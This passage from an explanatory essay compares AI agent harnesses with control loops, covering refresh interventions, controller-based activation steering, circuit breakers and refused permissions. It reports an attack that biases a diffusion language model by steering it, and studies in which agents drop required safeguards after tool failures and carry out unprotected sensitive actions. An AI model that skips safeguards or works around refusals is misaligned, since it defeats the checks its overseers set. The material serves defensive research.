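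The returned observation was therefore unnecessary for most of the rescues. But only one observation had been wrong, and the agent had taken four more actions since then, so it may already have had the information it needed from the refresh. Interruption alone doesn't explain the gain either, because asking the agent to replan without running the command added only 1.5 points on nearly the same set of tasks.

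A hint that names a broken tool is different because the agent may have no other way to learn about the fault. But Tian and colleagues did not compare their hint with an equally long message that contained no diagnosis. Pakhomov and colleagues made that comparison in their study of saved mistakes, and the informative note did better. The information in a hint probably accounts for much of its benefit only when the agent doesn't already have that information.

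Xiao and colleagues also found that a refresh can do harm. In a larger set of 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after a correct observation rescued two runs and ruined six. After an outdated observation, it rescued 17 and ruined 10. Back-calculation avoids this problem because its correction is zero whenever the actuator follows the command. An extra message to a model can change what it does next even if nothing is wrong, so the pseudocode reports only a difference.

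The researchers then trained a small statistical model to decide when a refresh was worthwhile. They tested it on 75 new tasks, each with a correct observation and three kinds of faulty one. Success rose from 70.3% without refreshes to 73.3%, and the model never triggered a refresh when the observation was correct. Its advantage over a simpler detector of suspicious observations was only 1.0 to 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. It also triggered a refresh in only one of the 75 runs with a missing observation, so a rule of this kind may miss almost all faults of some kinds.

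### An integrator inside a language model

The comparison with a controller can be exact in activation steering, the method used in the experiments with the "desperate" vector. Researchers usually fix the strength of the added vector in advance, but a controller can set it from a measured error.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that several common steering methods behave like proportional controllers and leave a steady error. They add an integral term that sums the error over the model's successive layers. In their tests, this term removed the steady error but caused overshoot, which a derivative term then reduced. The overshoot comes from the ordinary dynamics of the loop rather than from windup, because their formula sets no limit at which the steering command could saturate.

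*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that biases a diffusion language model's answers by steering it. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and revises its predictions for them over many steps before fixing each word. At each step, a proportional-integral controller compares the probability of a chosen answer with a target and adjusts the steering strength. If the strength it calculates falls outside the permitted range, the controller does not add that step's error to its running sum.

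This is conditional integration in the engineer's sense, with a numerical error, a numerical store and a known limit. At that limit, the controller freezes its store whether the error is positive or negative, as in the version that left the tank's valve stuck open. Here the proportional term largely prevents the controller from getting stuck, because it shrinks with the error and brings the requested strength back into range even though the store has not changed.

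However, the experiment doesn't show that freezing helped. With the main settings, the request could not pass its upper limit before step 37, even with the largest possible error at every step. The model fixed its last word at step 32, so freezing at that limit could not have changed an answer.

The controller can also detect saturation by comparing its computed output with a limit the designer chose, but an ordinary harness can't use a comparison like this to detect that a remote server is down.

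### When the harness misjudges the cause

Some limits on an agent are known, such as a cap of four workers, but others, such as a shared quota or the state of someone else's server, show up only when calls fail. Tian and colleagues point out that an agent cannot directly tell whether an error is transient.

A harness can treat repeated failures as evidence of a persistent fault, but the right threshold depends on how often calls fail in normal operation. If 10% of calls fail independently, a given set of three consecutive calls will all fail 1 time in 1,000. If 40% fail, that rises to about 64 times in 1,000, and a breaker that opens after three failures will often interrupt a working service. *Bench2Robust* makes persistent faults easier to distinguish from random ones than they would be in practice, because it allows at most two random faults in a row on the same tool. A third failure therefore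 means that the tool is blocked or that the agent's own call is wrong.

If the harness mistakes a failure the agent could fix for one it can't, the loop can get stuck. Suppose an agent connects to the wrong port and gets the error "connection refused", which looks like an outage. After three attempts the breaker opens, and each later probe fails because it uses the same wrong port, even though the server is running. The harness could avoid this by probing with a call that has worked before, and by showing the agent the original errors so that it can suggest another cause. If neither helps, the deadline in the pseudocode limits the damage.

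The opposite mistake lets the counters grow during an outage, as they would without classification. The cap on the worker level still limits the excess because it does not need a diagnosis. Classification should therefore supplement the cap, especially since most errors may remain unclassified, as they did in the software that Woo and colleagues built.

In the failed runs of Tian and colleagues, 48.6% of agents kept using tools intensively without recovering, and 26.7% stopped early or returned an invalid answer. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that the researchers set at the median. A harness that discourages futile effort could easily lead more agents to give up, so designers should measure how many solvable tasks its agents abandon as well as how many calls it saves.

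### Refused permission

The harness should leave refused permissions out of its failure count, as it does outages, but for a different reason. When a server is down, the agent can't complete the upload, and another route may be welcome. But a refusal may be meant to stop the agent from getting the same result another way. If the harness treats each refusal as an error to overcome, it increases the pressure to find a way around it.

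The loop should also respond differently to outages and refusals, because a probe is harmless during an outage, but repeating a refused request is another attempt to do something forbidden. After a refusal, the harness should ask someone with the authority to decide and wait for the answer. An expired login is a fixable failure if the agent is allowed to renew it. *Bench2Robust* treats refused access as one of its random faults, which a later call may not encounter, and advises the agent to retry any failed tool at least once. An agent trained this way could learn to dismiss refusals as random errors.

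*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent recovering from a tool failure can skip a safeguard. The tasks required a safeguard before a sensitive action, such as scanning a file before uploading it or validating access before querying a database. The researchers made tools fail and recorded whether agents carried on without the safeguard. They tested seven models, including several from 2024 and 2025.

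When faults hit the safeguard, agents dropped it after the failure in 41 of 249 runs. When faults were placed at random, they did so in 9 of 247, partly because fewer of those runs encountered a fault. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed its task. A harness that checks only whether the upload arrived would record a success and lower its counters. Even with working tools, 84 of 251 runs lacked the required protection, so failure was not the only cause.

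In a second experiment, the researchers varied how many times the safeguard failed before it worked again. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs with one fault, 16 of 36 with two and 20 of 36 with three. Each extra fault gives an agent another opportunity to drop the safeguard, so the total could rise even if the pressure to drop it did not grow. If the probability stayed at 7 in 36 after each fault, the totals would be about 35% with two faults and 48% with three. The observed 44% and 56% are somewhat higher, but with 36 runs in each group the difference could be chance. Qwen Plus showed no rise, dropping the safeguard in 13, 10 and 11 runs.

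Clearer reporting did little to prevent this. Agents dropped the safeguard about as often when the tool reported an explicit failure (43 of 143 runs) as when it reported an unknown status (48 of 142). In 68 runs, they went ahead with unprotected operations even after a verification tool correctly reported that the safeguard was not in place. Telling an agent how the result differed from its request can help it find a permitted route, but does not ensure that it takes one.

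Ma and colleagues therefore let software make the decision instead of the agent. The software checks the requirements immediately before each sensitive action and blocks the action if they are not met. None of the 576 runs with this protection lost a safeguard, compared with 97 of the 288 runs without it. A check that covers every way to take a sensitive action should produce that result by design, so the number of agents that still finished their work is more informative.

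Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When the safeguard's main service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone. It completed 21 of 33 when the software also explained what was missing and how to obtain it by a permitted route. DeepSeek Flash rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The permitted routes were available in both versions, so the explanation seems to have caused the improvement for these models.

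Permission can also change while a loop is running. In scripted tests, the researchers withdrew or altered an agent's authority after it had planned its recovery. A version that relied on the original authorization let all 112 outdated actions through, while a version that checked again before each action rejected all 112. A harness that resumes after a long pause should also check again before each action, because its earlier permission may no longer be valid.
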